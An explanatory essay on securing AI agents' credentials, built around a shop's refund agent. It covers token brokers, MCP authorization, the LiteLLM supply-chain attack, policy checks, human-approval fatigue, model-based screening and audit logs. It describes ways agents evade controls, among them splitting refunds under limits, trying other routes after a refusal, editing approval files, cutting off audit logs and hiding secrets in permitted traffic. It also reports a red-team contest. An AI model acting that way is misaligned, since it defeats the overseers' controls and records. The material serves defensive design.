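The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), apply OAuth to servers reached over the web. The client must name the server it wants a token for. That server must check that the authorization server issued the token for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. If somebody steals a token meant for the shop's order server, the payment server will reject it.

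The July 2026 revision also tightened the rules for clients that use several authorization servers at once. According to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, an attacker can make such a client attribute a response to the wrong server without breaking any encryption. Clients must now check the issuer's name when a response includes it.

Authorization as a whole is optional, however. A local server, which runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the client, should take its credentials from its environment. In practice, these are often permanent keys stored in environment variables, the arrangement a broker is supposed to replace.

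Under the protocol, a server should tell the client which scopes an operation needs, and the client should request only those. But when the agent later needs another scope, the client requests a new token that combines it with the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps access it may still need. The support agent might start the morning with only `orders:read` and hold `refunds:create` as well from the first refund onwards. A broker that issues a separate token for each action avoids this build-up.

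The specification leaves the workings of the authorization server to whoever runs it, so the shop must still decide what each agent can get a token for and build the component that enforces those decisions. In a roadmap from the summer of 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) acknowledge that authorization is built around a person approving access in a browser. An agent that answers customers overnight has no one there to approve its access. The maintainers plan to finish support for DPoP and define a standard way for servers to recognise an agent's own identity.

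In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how servers handle authentication in practice. They searched the internet for MCP servers, contacted 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 as live. Of the live servers, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 29.00% used a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

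The first figure is probably less alarming than it sounds. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one belonged to a company's customer records system and was meant for internal use. It let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home addresses.

A grant can't protect a server that doesn't require credentials. Even if the company put its agent behind a broker, limited the agent to one record per request and logged every request, a stranger could still read all the records by connecting directly. The company has to make the server require credentials or arrange its network so that only the broker can reach it. Servers with static keys are easier to handle, since the broker can hold the key and make the calls. Only the servers that use OAuth, less than a third of the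 total, are obvious candidates for short-lived tokens.

OAuth didn't guarantee good security either. The researchers tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program sign itself up with an authorization server without anyone's approval. An attacker can register a program whose replies go to the attacker's address, then send a victim a link to the server's genuine approval page. If the victim approves, the server sends the attacker a code that the attacker may be able to exchange for a token.

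These 119 aren't a representative sample of OAuth servers. The researchers considered only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, and had to drop another 316 because company access controls kept them out. Those 316 may well have been among the better protected. The July 2026 specification has since deprecated dynamic registration, keeping it only for compatibility with older servers.

### Products that do part of the job

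A company can buy or download several of these parts today. Amazon's Security Token Service issues temporary keys for Amazon's cloud, each with a chosen lifetime and a policy that narrows what it can do. GitHub issues short-lived tokens, limited to particular repositories, to applications that a customer has installed. Hartman lists both as ways for a broker to create tokens. Each works only for its own platform, so a company whose agent uses Amazon, GitHub and a payment service still needs a broker to hold the agent's grant and decide on its requests.

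The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets a company's central login system control access to MCP servers, so employees don't have to approve each one in a browser. The protocol's maintainers described it as stable in their 2026 roadmap. The extension controls whether a client gets access, but it doesn't set limits such as a $100 maximum on a refund.

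LiteLLM is closer to a broker that makes the call itself. It is a gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to the chosen language models, and it holds the keys for the firms that sell access to those models. An attack on LiteLLM has become the standard example of what can go wrong when one piece of software holds so many keys. Its developer resumed releases after the attack, with version 1.83.0 on 30 March 2026.

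### The objection that a broker gathers secrets in one place

On 24 March 2026 someone uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site for installing Python software. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The added code searched a machine for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials and database passwords, then sent what it found to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which first reported the release to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code could spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run a company's software together.

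The attackers seem to have reached PyPI through Trivy, a security scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's automated build system did not specify which version of Trivy to use, and so ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, where the passwords for publishing new versions were stored as permanent secrets. The scanner could read those passwords even though it had no need to publish anything. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, describe this as their current understanding rather than a final finding.

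Estimates of the damage count different things. Hartman cites more than 300 GB of stolen credentials affecting about 500,000 corporate identities, while LiteLLM's own account gives no total. In August, Corgea (2026), a security vendor, repeated a reconstruction which estimated that roughly 434,000 automated build pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations were exposed. Exposure here doesn't mean that the attackers took or used anyone's secrets. Customers who ran the official packaged version of the gateway were not affected, because it used fixed versions of its components.

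Hartman presents the attack as a reason to have a credential broker, and the argument is good for the machines where agents run. If the shop's support agent had installed the poisoned package, the thief would have found the permanent payment key in the first version of the shop, but at most a one-minute token in the second. However, a broker also contains components downloaded from elsewhere. If the poisoned package had been part of the broker's credential delivery point, it would have run in the only process allowed to open the vault.

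The draft rates compromise of the credential delivery point as critical and calls it the most valuable target in the design. It therefore aims to make the delivery point hard to enter and to leave little inside it. The delivery point should have no command line for an intruder to use, and it should be able to contact only the few outside addresses it needs. The limit on outside addresses would have been useful against the LiteLLM code, which had to send the data it stole to an unfamiliar domain. The delivery point must also wipe each key as soon as it has minted a token, and must not keep copies.

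Wiping keys works against an intruder who reads the memory only once. An intruder who keeps access can wait for the next refund and copy the payment key from memory, or request it directly from the vault. According to the draft, the minting model can't avoid holding the key in memory briefly. If the broker makes the calls itself, it handles the real key even more often.

A hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, can sign requests without releasing the private key if the service accepts signatures. But the payment service requires the shop's payment key itself, a string of characters, so the broker has to read it out at some point. The module can still restrict who can request the key and make bulk copying harder. The draft also suggests planting canary credentials in the vault, which are fake keys that no honest program would use. An intruder who copies all the keys and tries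 them will probably set off an alarm.

The benefit of separating deciding from delivering depends on where the parts run. Malware with full control of a laptop can reach every process on it, so it is hard to accept Hartman's claim that the trust model is the same on a single computer as in a large company. A small business could instead pay a provider to run the broker, which the draft also considers, but the provider would then hold keys for many customers, as Drift did.

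LiteLLM's repairs follow much the same principles as a broker. The company is moving to short-lived publishing credentials and running its security scans in a separate environment from its releases. Both changes are needed, because a compromised scanner that could still ask for a publishing credential would request a new one whenever the old one expired.

### Making the broker the only route

An agent can also bypass the broker by using a key it finds in another program's configuration file on the same machine, or by reaching a service that requires no credential. Hartman's solution comes from products that control employees' use of cloud services. Their makers have dealt with the same problem for over a decade, and learned that blocking direct connections in the network works better than relying on a program to use the approved route.

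For the shop, this could mean a firewall rule that stops the agent from contacting the payment service, or a change to the internal address system that points the payment service's name to the broker. Both work well when the broker makes the calls, but badly with the draft's recommended method. There, the agent uses its token to call the service directly, so the network has to leave that route open. Anyone steering the agent could then use the route with a permanent key found elsewhere.

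To get around this, the draft proposes a small filter beside the agent that inspects outgoing calls and lets through only those carrying a token from the broker. The filter closes the gap if it can recognise these tokens and the agent can't switch it off. It also brings back some of the delay and complexity that minting was supposed to avoid. None of the draft's three feature lists includes network enforcement, so a company working through them could miss it.

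Some calls may get past the filter, for instance by tunnelling through an allowed address. The shop can detect these afterwards by comparing the payment service's records with the broker's. If the service paid a refund that the broker never authorised, somebody has another way to issue refunds. The comparison won't stop the first such refund, but it may reveal a forgotten key in time to prevent many more.

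Hartman concedes that some environments, such as shared development machines without isolation, can't enforce these rules. Coding agents often work on such machines, with a developer's own keys in nearby folders. Even if a broker makes those keys unnecessary for the agent, the agent can still read them unless someone removes them from the machine or runs the agent in a container without access to them.

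## Policy checks and human approval before a credential is issued

Once the broker is the only route to the payment service, the safety of a refund depends on what the broker checks before it issues a token. The broker can require several kinds of evidence, but an attacker who controls the agent can supply some of them without help.

| Precondition | What it means for the $40 refund | Can a manipulated agent satisfy it alone? |
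|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | The request comes from the shop's support agent | Yes, because it is the shop's support agent |
| Policy match | The grant covers refunds with these arguments | Often, by choosing arguments that fit |
| Spending limit | $40 is under $100, and today's refunds are under their ceiling | It can keep each refund under $100, but can't alter the daily total if that comes from payment records |
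| Valid ticket | An open ticket from this customer concerns order 4417 | Only if the broker takes the agent's word for it |
| Unchanged target | Nobody has refunded or cancelled the order in the meantime | No, if the broker reads the order itself |
| Human approval | A named person agreed to this exact refund | No, but its explanation may sway that person |

The broker can safely rely on a fact supplied by the agent if the token restricts the agent to it. If the agent asks for $40 and gets a token that authorizes a payment of exactly $40, it gains nothing by lying about the amount. A ticket number, however, is a claim about the shop's records, and a manipulated agent can quote any open ticket, or open a new one if it has permission. The broker therefore has to look up the ticket and check that it came from the customer who placed order 4417.

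None of these lookups shows that the lamp is cracked. To confirm the damage, the shop needs a photograph or the lamp itself. Otherwise, it has to accept that some customers will lie about small amounts.

### The Open Agent Passport

The policy match and the spending limit are the easiest of these checks to automate. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes the Open Agent Passport (OAP), a specification for checking every tool call before it runs. A passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. A policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. When the agent asks for a refund, OAP works through these steps:

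1. If the passport isn't active, refuse.
2. If the passport doesn't list refunds among the agent's capabilities, refuse.
3. Find the policy pack for refunds. If there isn't one, refuse.
4. If the passport's assurance level is too low, refuse. Refunds need level 2, which stands for a verified GitHub account.
5. Apply the pack's rules. Refuse if the amount is over the limit for one transaction, the currency is unsupported or the reason code isn't on the permitted list.
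6. If the passport requires human approval, send the request to a person.
7. Otherwise, allow the refund.

Uchibeke claims five properties for this algorithm. The same inputs always produce the same decision, because no language model takes part. Every valid input gets a decision. The algorithm fails closed, refusing the call when something it needs is missing. No call can run without an approval, and every decision leaves a signed record.

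Uchibeke claims that no call can run without an approval, but acknowledges that this depends on more than the algorithm. OAP is a hook that the agent's software has to run before each call. If an attacker controls that software, or the agent starts a script that makes its own calls, the hook may never run. A broker using the same algorithm could give a stronger guarantee, because an agent that skipped the check would have no token.

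The rules only compare numbers and check whether items are in lists. They always finish quickly, but they can't look anything up. The refund pack in the paper requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, but not an order or a customer, so a $40 refund on the stranger's order 5120 would pass. The reason code adds little protection against a manipulated agent, which can pick any code from the permitted list.

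OAP also evaluates each call separately. The sample passport includes a daily cap, but the refund rules don't refer to it. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

Totals won't catch every harmful series of permitted actions. Suppose the agent may refund a broken lamp or send a new one, but may do both only if the customer returns the broken one. Whether it may pay the refund then depends on what it has already done. Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* that a checker with no memory can't handle such cases, because it receives the same refund request whether or not the agent has already sent a new lamp, and has to give the same answer.

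Their own system checks each change in the agent's plan against the task that a person approved, and ignores the agent's free-text description of its goals. In 48 test cases where the plan had drifted beyond the task, it never allowed a forbidden result. It also completed the 48 matching harmless cases. A simpler checker that remembered every past action let 11 of the drifted cases through, because the fault lay in something other than past actions, such as out-of-date information. The tests used a small formal model that listed every action and state in advance, and a business would have to write its own list.

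### What the banking contest measured

Uchibeke tested OAP in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. OAP made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. On the easiest of five levels, which had a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. On the hardest, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

The easiest level allowed almost any transfer, and OAP approved 581 of the 586 requests that reached it. Attempts at this level failed mainly because the model didn't request a transfer, which happened about a quarter of the time. At the hardest level, the passport listed no capabilities and set a limit of $0. Step two of the algorithm refuses every transfer from such a passport, honest or not.

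The contest therefore confirms that persuading the model doesn't change the policy. It doesn't show how well a policy separates good transfers from bad ones, which the shop's grant must do because it allows some refunds. The paper also describes the hardest level as permitting small transfers to approved recipients. That would have been a better test, but it is inconsistent with a passport that permits nothing.

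The three levels in between might show more, but Uchibeke compares only the two extremes and leaves the full analysis to a later paper. The contest also had no honest customers, so it could not measure how many legitimate transfers OAP would have refused. Participants chose their own levels, so those who attempted the hardest ones may have differed from the rest. Uchibeke founded APort, the company that develops OAP and ran the contest. The step that sends a request to a person exists only in the specification, so the contest provides no evidence about borderline requests.

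Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The median decision took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, not counting the network trip between the agent and the server. Running the check locally took longer, at 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate Python process.

### Checking that nothing has changed

A decision that is correct when the broker makes it can be wrong by the time the agent acts on it. The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, designed for changes to cloud infrastructure, therefore checks again just before the action.

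The agent sends its proposal to a separate admission service, which reviews it and signs a certificate. The certificate specifies the exact operation, its target and its arguments. It also records the target's current state, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a value that works only once. In the shop, the certificate might permit a $40 refund on order 4417 and record that nobody has refunded that order.

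When the agent presents the certificate, the broker checks the signature and compares the request with what the certificate allows. It confirms that the certificate is still valid and that the policy hasn't changed. Then it reads the order again and refuses to issue the credential if, for example, a colleague has since refunded the order by phone.

The broker also reserves the nonce in a database before it mints a credential. If the agent's connection drops and it sends the same request again, the broker refuses the second one, even if the first failed. This prevents a double refund, but it can block a legitimate retry. After a crash, the broker can sometimes check with the target whether the change went through. If it can't, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for a new one.

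When the broker compares a target's current state with its earlier state, it should tolerate some differences. In a simulated workload, a broker with zero tolerance refused 4.2% of requests because the target had changed, even if only in its description. A corrected phone number shouldn't block a refund, so a shop would compare only the fields relevant to the refund, such as whether the customer has paid and whether anyone has already refunded the order.

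These checks took 28.2 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud, AWS:

| Step | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the certificate and match the request | 0.25 ms | 0.28 ms |
| Reserve the nonce | 3.20 ms | 3.20 ms |
| Check for changed state | 12.10 ms | 85.30 ms |
| Mint the credential | 12.10 ms | 46.70 ms |
| Write the outcome record | 0.55 ms | 1.42 ms |
| Total | 28.20 ms | 136.90 ms |

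Checking for changed state is the slowest step on AWS, taking 62% of the total time. On Kubernetes, it ties with minting as the slowest step, at 43% each. The paper's text also gives 105.2 milliseconds for minting on AWS, but only the 46.7 milliseconds in its tables is consistent with the total.

The measurements were taken one request at a time and exclude the admission review, which could easily take longer than everything in the table if a person or several language models carry it out. The review also decides whether the action is sensible. The broker would carry out a foolish refund if the admission service had certified it, although in tests with 1,000 cases of each kind it refused every reused nonce, every request that didn't match its certificate and every change to a target whose state had since changed.

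### Sending a request to a person

Some refunds need a judgement that a lookup can't provide. For example, a regular customer might ask for $250 because a lamp scorched a table, and somebody has to decide whether to believe the claim.

Hartman sorts requests into three approval tiers. The broker automatically approves low-risk requests that fit the policy and the agent's usual behaviour. For moderate-risk or unusual requests, it sends a notification to a person's device. For destructive or administrator-level actions, that person must also pass a multi-factor check based on the FIDO2 standard, for example with a security key. Codes sent by text message are not accepted. In the shop, the $40 refund would go through automatically, the $250 refund would go to the support manager's phone, and deleting the payment history would also require the security key.

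Hartman says requests should go to the agent's owner or the responsible team, because they know what the agent is for and what it normally does. A shared queue would send the $250 refund to someone who doesn't know whether customers often report scorched tables. The draft also allows routing by service, so requests to a billing system can go to the finance team.

If nobody answers within five minutes, the broker refuses the request by default. This is safer than treating silence as consent, but a customer who writes at three in the morning may have to wait. The draft also suggests passing a timed-out request to a manager or a backup, but doesn't explain how this fits with refusing it at the same moment. A sensible reading is that the broker should try the backup first and refuse if that person doesn't answer either.

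An attacker will try to stay in the automatic tier, for example by requesting three $90 refunds instead of one $270 refund, so the boundary between the tiers also needs to depend on a running total. The draft's minimum version of the broker, which a company can install on its own, has no human approval step. That step comes only with the second of three feature levels.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

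Human approval helps only if the approver pays attention. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and the company's newer figure, from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97%.

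A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because most of the requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses only those ten approves 99%, while a careless one who refuses 70 at random approves only 93% but will probably let at least nine of the dangerous ones through.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of attention.

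An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence, because the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic was testing a product meant to replace these prompts, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, most testers missed the command early in the session, before 50 prompts could have tired them, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

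Human approval may fail partly because prompts tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review played a role in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains.

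People did better in a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When prompts showed actions that went beyond the task, the group that relied on human approval accepted 40.3% of those actions, and the two other groups accepted 46.1% and 66.8%. The actions and the setting differed from Anthropic's, so the two results can't be compared closely. The experiment also tested whether people could avoid the prompts by writing their own rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than human approval did, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

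Fatigue is harder to distinguish from earned trust outside experiments. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% approved more over time and 35% approved less. Some of those who approved more may have learned that the agent writes good code, but the study favours habit as the explanation because of how reviewers' effort in writing comments changed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep moving, so a tool shouldn't treat it as growing trust.

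Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A shop's staff can't switch off the broker as easily, but a support manager who gets 80 notifications a day will probably ask for a higher automatic limit.

### Keeping approvals meaningful

Hartman proposes limits on how many approval requests an agent can send, a flag for unusual patterns, and a mandatory pause after a run of approvals. Limits and pauses give the approver a rest, but they don't stop requests from arriving. An attacker could use up the agent's request allowance and block genuine refunds. If the pause lasts longer than the five-minute timeout and there is no backup approver, the broker will refuse requests that arrive during it.

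The draft also suggests testing approvers with harmless requests that look suspicious, but an approver who refuses everything suspicious will pass every test. Anthropic's method of inserting a dangerous request and blocking its effect measures the more important failure, which is approving a dangerous request. The shop could do the same with an invented refund to a stranger's account, as long as the payment service never receives it. Hartman accepts that technical controls can't fully solve the problem.

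For code review, *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. Rotation conflicts with sending requests to the agent's owner. In a small organization, only one or two people may know the agent well enough to review its requests, so checking a sample of past approvals is more practical than rotation. None of these measures comes with a test of whether it helps people catch dangerous requests more often.

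Better information on the screen should help people judge requests. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone. For the $250 refund, the manager's screen could add a warning that the shop may not get the money back.

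Asking a person to approve a whole plan interrupts them less often, and Anthropic's 39% figure suggests that people engage with plans. But a plan such as "resolve today's complaints" doesn't specify refund amounts or recipients, so the broker would still have to check every refund against the grant.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes giving the agent a budget for extra permissions, with repeated requests using more of it. The owner would get one combined request when the budget ran out. This could spare the owner many small decisions, but nobody has tested it, and the paper notes that an agent has no reason of its own to save its budget.

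The option with the most evidence is to have another model screen the requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, published in May 2026, found no product that used risk-based screening. By August, Anthropic was making auto mode, which screens requests this way, the default for most Claude Code subscribers. The screening model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a request approved. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

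Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. Willison agrees that it is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let 11% through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic says that in most of these misses the system identified the danger but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

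The shop couldn't adopt this design unchanged. Claude Code's user is normally a developer with authority over the work, so the screen treats that person's messages as evidence of permission. The support agent's user is a customer, who has no authority over the shop's money. If he asks for a full refund on order 5120, his message is evidence only that he wants the money. A screen for refunds would have to ignore the customer's claims about what he is entitled to and use the shop's own records.

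*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way when someone refuses permission. OAP makes this easier by telling the agent which rule it broke. An agent that can't refund $250 may try three smaller refunds or a store credit. The approver's screen should therefore show earlier refusals on the same order, so the manager can recognise a request that someone has already turned down.

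## Writing the audit record before the action

The support manager can see an earlier refusal only if the broker recorded it. Records matter even more for refunds that go through. The broker records that it is about to allow a refund, and the refund goes ahead only after storage confirms the write. The broker then adds a second record with the outcome. Databases use the same order to survive crashes, but they can also undo their own half-finished changes, which a shop can't do with an email it has sent.

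The order matters because the log and the payment service are separate systems, and the broker can't update both at the same instant. A crash can always happen between the two updates, so the shop can only choose which system will already have been updated if it does.

### A crash at each point of the refund

Suppose the broker makes the payment call itself, so that it handles every step of the $40 refund on order 4417.

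| When the broker crashes | What the log contains | Does the customer have the $40? | What happens after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before storage confirms the authorization record | Usually nothing | No | The agent asks again |
| After that record, before the call | Authorization only | No | The broker checks with the payment service, then retries or closes the record |
| After the payment, before the reply arrives | Authorization only | Yes | The broker checks with the payment service, then adds the outcome |
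| After the reply, before the outcome record | Authorization only | Yes | The same |
| After the outcome record | Both records | Yes | The broker tells the agent |

The cases in the three middle rows leave identical logs, so the broker can't determine from its own log whether the customer has the money. It has to query the payment service. Retrying without checking could pay the customer twice, unless the service accepts an idempotency key, an identifier that makes repeated copies of a request count as one.

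The system in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) counts an action as done only when the service that carried it out returns a matching receipt. A missing receipt doesn't count as a refusal, because the reply can get lost after the service has acted.

If the broker pays first and records afterwards, a crash in between leaves a payment with no record, and nothing in the log would prompt anyone to look for it. Writing the record first prevents this. The worst result is then an open entry that somebody has to look up and close.

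If the agent receives a token and makes the call itself, the broker can still write the authorization record, but it never handles the payment or the reply. The agent's report of the outcome is unreliable, since a manipulated agent could claim that a refund had failed and ask for another token. The outcome in the audit record should come from the payment service's records.

Hartman's draft comes close to this rule by forbidding the broker to issue credentials while the audit trail is unavailable. But a log can be working when the broker checks it and still lose the next record. The draft's summary of the process also puts logging last of nine steps, after the token has expired. A broker that followed this sequence could pass the availability check, issue a token and crash before recording it. It would be safer to require confirmation that the record for a token has been written before the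 broker issues that token.

### When a record counts as stored

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually reports success immediately but keeps the data in memory and copies it to disk a little later. The operating system still finishes the copy if only the broker crashes, but a power failure destroys the last few records, and one of them may be the authorization for a refund that the payment service has already made.

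To avoid this, the broker has to sync the file, which means telling the operating system to write the data to disk and waiting for confirmation. If the log is on another machine, the broker has to wait for that machine to acknowledge the record after its own sync. Putting the record in a queue of outgoing messages isn't enough, because the queue may be in memory.

Protecting the authorization record from loss matters more than protecting the outcome record. If the outcome record is lost, the broker can query the payment service again, but without the authorization record, nothing would prompt it to do so.

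### One record, 120 calls

Recording a token before issuing it is different from recording each action before it happens. An agent that uses a 60-second token twice a second makes 120 calls under one authorization record. If the token permits any refund up to $100, that record could cover $12,000 in refunds. The log would still be accurate, because the broker issued only one token.

Surapani and colleagues argue for checking every tool call as it happens, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. A one-minute token is far narrower than the credentials they have in mind, but an agent can reuse it within that minute without another check. A five-second token would still allow ten calls, and might cut off legitimate ones on a slow connection.

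There are better remedies, which differ in what they demand of the payment service:

| Remedy | Calls behind one record | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker makes each call | One | A broker that can parse the service's requests | An outage of the broker stops every call |
| A single-use token | One | A service that remembers which tokens it has accepted | With a broad token, the record doesn't show which refund the agent made |
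| A token bound to its arguments | Up to 120, all identical | A service that compares each call with the token | The agent repeats the refund, unless the service refuses a second one |

Combining the last two gives a token that can pay $40 on order 4417 once. The record the broker writes when it issues the token then describes the only thing the token can do. If the reply gets lost, the agent can't retry with the same token. It has to request a new one, and the broker should check whether the first payment went through before issuing it.

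Many services don't yet support this combination. Hartman sketches a future token format with a unique identifier, so that a service can detect reuse, and a hash of the agent's original request. Until services adopt this format, the shop does better to have the broker make each refund call. A one-minute token is fine for looking up public product descriptions, as long as whoever reads the log knows that the entry covers a minute of access, not a single lookup.

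### What goes into a decision record

Faramesh, a control layer made by a company of the same name, ties each record to one exact action. According to *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), the software first puts the agent's request into a standard form, so that requests that differ only in field order produce the same hash. It then permits, defers or denies the action. The decision record contains the action's hash, the policy version, a hash of the relevant system state, the decision, the time and the previous record's hash. A tool runs only if it receives a signed permission for the same action hash.

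With these fields, an auditor can repeat a decision, because the same action, policy and state must give the same answer. The shop could also run last month's refunds through a stricter policy and count how many it would have stopped. But a hash can only confirm a copy that somebody has kept. If the shop has since overwritten the state of order 4417, the auditor can't recover the old values from the hash. The sample record in the paper also has no field for the outcome, so the shop would need a second record to establish that the customer received the money.

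Fatmi tested a million copies of the same request, spread over 64 workers, and the action never ran twice. The software recognises duplicates by the action's hash, which protects against double refunds. But if a customer is owed $40 for each of two cracked lamps on one order, the second refund would look like a repeat unless the request includes something to tell the lamps apart. A policy can also allow repeats explicitly.

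The results on bypassing the control are harder to accept. The paper reports that no attempt to run a tool without a valid permission succeeded, but it also reports "coverage" of 0.9987, which by its own definition means that about 13 in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberate test probes, but that doesn't explain why the probes were counted as having run.

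### Zero-Trust Agent Cells

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, October 2026), a single-author preprint, tests the ordering more fully. It presents Zero-Trust Agent Cells, a broker for coding agents that carries out every action itself. The agent runs in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, where it can't read its project's files, open network connections or start programs. It can only send signed requests to the broker.

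An action can affect something other than what a check approved. For example, a check may approve a file name that later leads to a different file. Similarly, a support manager might approve a refund on "the customer's latest order", and the customer might place a bigger order before the money goes out. The broker therefore works out which file a name leads to before it decides, shows that file to the reviewer, and checks again when it opens the file.

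An approval is valid only for the agent that requested it, the exact parameters and the object the reviewer saw. It expires after ten minutes and works once. For a commit, the approval also covers the prepared code changes, so the agent can't add another file after the reviewer has agreed. Commey added these bindings after finding that an earlier version lacked them. Some other repository operations, such as merging, still lack the full protection.

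#### Records before effects

The broker appends an authorization record before an allowed action runs and a final record with the result afterwards. If it can't write the authorization record, the action doesn't run. If it can't write the final record, it reports an audit failure, but the action's effect remains.

Commey left syncing of the audit log off during the measurements, but the broker did sync the files it wrote for the agent. Although the broker wrote the audit record first, a power cut could therefore preserve a changed file and destroy the record that authorised the change.

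The broker always syncs a separate replay log, a list of request identifiers that stops anyone from sending an old request again. After a power cut, an identifier in that list with no matching audit record would show that a record was missing, but not what the agent had done.

The replay log also shows roughly how long a sync takes. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds. Authentication accounts for 3.6 of those, mostly because it syncs the replay log. Signing and appending an audit record takes only 0.12 milliseconds. Syncing both audit records would probably add about 7 milliseconds, and syncing only the authorization record about half that.

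One authorization record can still cover many actions, even though the broker makes each call. When the agent asks it to run a Python script, the broker records that request and starts the script in its own sandbox. The script may then change dozens of files. The sandbox limits which files it can change, but all the changes share one authorization record.

#### The 74 attacks

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks in seven categories and ran them against several setups. Each test checked whether the attacker had reached the goal, such as getting a secret off the machine, instead of relying on the broker's reply.

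| Setup | Succeeded | Waiting for a reviewer | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| The same list, with a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| Broker, but no sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| Full system | 2 | 14 | 58 |

The suite includes reconstructions of ten published incidents. All ten got past the list of permitted tools. The full system blocked seven and sent three to a reviewer.

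Both attacks that beat the full system disguised a secret inside traffic to an address the policy allowed. An audit log wouldn't help much here, because it would show two ordinary, permitted requests.

The 14 attacks held for review are stopped only if a reviewer refuses them. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, so counting all 14 as stopped would be optimistic. The reviewers here would at least have better information, since the screen shows the real file's name rather than the agent's label for it.

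The agent also gets less done. With the full system, it completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval requests, and 4 of 7 longer workflows. With either of the simpler defences, it completed everything. The failed workflows needed a program that starts other programs, a virtual environment (a private set of Python tools) or a form of commit that the broker doesn't support. Many developers use all three regularly, and some would probably switch the broker off.

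The comparison is useful, but the two successes in 74 don't predict how often future attacks would succeed. Commey designed both the system and the attacks, used one small Python project on a Mac, and imitated commercial sandboxes instead of running them. While extending the suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the system that the existing attacks had missed. All eight now have fixes, but the system may well have other flaws.

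### Hash chains and who keeps the log

Ten attacks succeeded only when the agent had no sandbox around it. In one, the agent edited the approvals file to approve its own request. In another, it cut the end off the audit log, which shows why a log is of little use as evidence against an agent that can edit it.

Hash chaining makes edits to the audit log detectable, because each record includes the hash of the record before it. Suppose record 51 authorises a $40 refund and somebody changes the amount to $400. The hash of record 51 will no longer match the copy in record 52, and anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Commey's broker also signs every record, and when it starts up it will not add to a damaged log. It can check about 44,000 records a second, so verifying a million takes under half a minute.

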